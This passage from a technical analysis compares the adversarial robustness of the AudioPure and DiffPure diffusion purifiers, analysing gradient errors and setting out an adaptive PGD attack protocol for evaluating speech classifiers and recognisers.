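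The two purifiers also hide a perturbation about equally well, despite their different settings. DiffPure's noise on small photographs has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1, thirteen times AudioPure's. But an image perturbation at the full L-infinity budget is also larger, with an L2 norm of 3.5 on that scale, compared with 0.253 for a one-second clip. The distance between the clean and attacked inputs, measured in standard deviations of the noise, is

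√ᾱ ‖δ‖ / √(1 − ᾱ) ≈ 10.3

in both cases. Someone who knew the perturbation could therefore detect it as easily after AudioPure's noising as after DiffPure's. If AudioPure is really much more robust, the reason must lie in its denoiser, the classifier or the speech itself.

The accuracy of adversarially trained models roughly indicates how hard each task is at its perturbation budget. It was 71% for both images and spoken digits. Attacks with better gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to well below 71%, while AudioPure's published accuracy is 13 points above it. The comparison slightly favors images, because the image baseline is the best of several published models, while the audio baseline is a single model trained with a standard recipe. A stronger adversarially trained speech classifier would narrow AudioPure's lead.

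If better gradients lowered AudioPure's accuracy by the same 25 points as DiffPure's, its L-infinity accuracy would be about 59%, close to the student re-run's 63%. That agreement may be a coincidence, and it shows only that the re-run's L-infinity figure is not implausible.

Like DiffPure, AudioPure draws fresh noise before and during denoising on every run. On images, Sun and colleagues found that DiffPure's accuracy was 48.0% with noise in the reverse process and 37.5% with a sampler that leaves it out. An attack on AudioPure therefore has to average over both kinds of noise. Wu and colleagues averaged only adjoint gradients, so it is unknown how much averaging would help with exact gradients.

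### Where audio may differ

AudioPure runs three reverse steps, compared with DiffPure's hundred. The shorter chain might make AudioPure's original test more reliable than DiffPure's, but its large steps increase the adjoint solver's error.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of that error. Take one frequency band at one moment in the recording, and let S be the variance of clean speech there. If the noise level after n forward steps is σₙ² and the network denoises ideally, reverse step n multiplies a perturbation in that band by

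(S + σₙ₋₁²) / (S + σₙ²)

The intermediate terms cancel over all the steps, so the purifier passes a share S/(S + σ²) of the perturbation, where S is the variance of the speech and σ² is 0.0006 for three steps. That share is 94% for speech with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 14% for speech with a standard deviation of 0.01.

An exact gradient therefore weights the loud band 6.6 times as heavily as the quiet one, while BPDA with an identity backward pass weights them equally. An adjoint solver that evaluates each step one noise level too low, and treats the last level as having no effect, would weight the loud band about four times as heavily. In this linear model, the adjoint gradient is distorted but still useful. But real networks are not linear, and the adjoint method did badly on images even though DiffPure's steps are small, so large steps cannot be the only problem.

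The same model implies that purification should widen the gap between L2 and L-infinity attacks. An attacker facing a purifier does best by hiding the perturbation under loud speech. An L-infinity budget limits the perturbation at each moment, while an L2 attacker can move energy from the silences to the word. The student re-run found a 34-point gap for AudioPure, but Wu and colleagues' test found none, which makes their L2 score more doubtful than the re-run's.

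Speech clips also contain more values than small photographs. A one-second clip has 16,000 samples, five times as many, and a seven-second sentence has 112,000. With more samples, an attacker can achieve the same total effect with a smaller change to each one. Each step of the network also needs more memory, though checkpointing or a larger graphics card should be enough for sentences of this length.

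For whole sentences, the result depends on the attacker's goal. To insert a chosen phrase, the attacker needs the recogniser to transcribe every word as intended, despite noise the attacker cannot predict. If each of 12 words independently has a 90% chance of surviving a given run, the whole phrase survives only 28% of the time. Randomness may therefore protect a recogniser against exact commands better than it protects a keyword classifier. Ruining the transcript is much easier, because any wrong word helps and different words can fail on different runs.

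In speaker verification, the attacker has to move one score past a threshold, much as in keyword recognition. The image results probably carry over best to these two tasks and least well to targeted transcription.

### The missing experiment

Existing attack methods would be enough for a better test of AudioPure, because its three reverse steps can run as ordinary discrete steps, which software can differentiate exactly. This change should not weaken the purifier. Sun and colleagues measured almost the same accuracy for DiffPure with a continuous solver (47.7%) as with discrete steps (48.0%).

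The first check would take minutes. The tester fixes the noise ξ, picks a random direction u and a small number h, and compares the computed slope with a direct measurement:

uᵀ∇L(x; ξ) ≈ [L(x + hu; ξ) − L(x − hu; ξ)] / 2h

If the two sides agree for many clips and directions, the gradient is right. Running the same check on the adjoint gradient would show how far off it was in the original test. Counting how often the two gradients have the same sign would also help, since L-infinity PGD uses only the sign.

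The full attack could then proceed as follows:

1. Run PGD for at least 100 steps with exact gradients, averaging 20 noise draws per step. Increase the steps and the draws separately until accuracy stops falling.
2. Attack under both norms, and try several step sizes, since Wu and colleagues list budgets and step counts for their attacks but no step size.
3. Start some of the L2 runs from the finished L-infinity perturbations. The L2 attack then begins with everything the L-infinity attack found.
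4. Repeat each attack from several random starting points. Choose the best result for each clip on one set of noise draws and score it on another, so that a lucky draw doesn't decide the outcome.
5. Raise the L-infinity budget through 0.004, 0.008 and 0.016 to 0.05, with 100 steps or more each time. Accuracy should eventually approach zero, including at ten purification steps, where the original ten-step attack made almost no use of a larger budget.

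For scoring, the tester could purify each finished recording and each clean clip ten times, with fresh noise each time, and report single-run and worst-of-ten accuracy. The share of failed runs for each clip would be more useful than either number.

About 600 clips would narrow the confidence interval for a score near 84% to three points either side. With 100 steps and 20 draws, each clip takes roughly an hour, so one attack under one norm would take about 600 hours on a single graphics card, or less if draws are processed in parallel. A tester could reduce this time by running a faster attack first and using restarts only on the clips where it fails.

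Testers should also run the same attack on the adversarially trained classifier, to see whether AudioPure keeps its 13-point lead, and on a system that adds AudioPure's noise without denoising. The noise-only test would show how much the denoiser adds on keywords, which nobody has yet measured separately from the effect of the noise under an adaptive attack. For transcription, testers would keep the exact gradients and the averaging but replace the classifier's loss with one that raises the word error rate. They would report that rate and how often the attack produces its target phrase.
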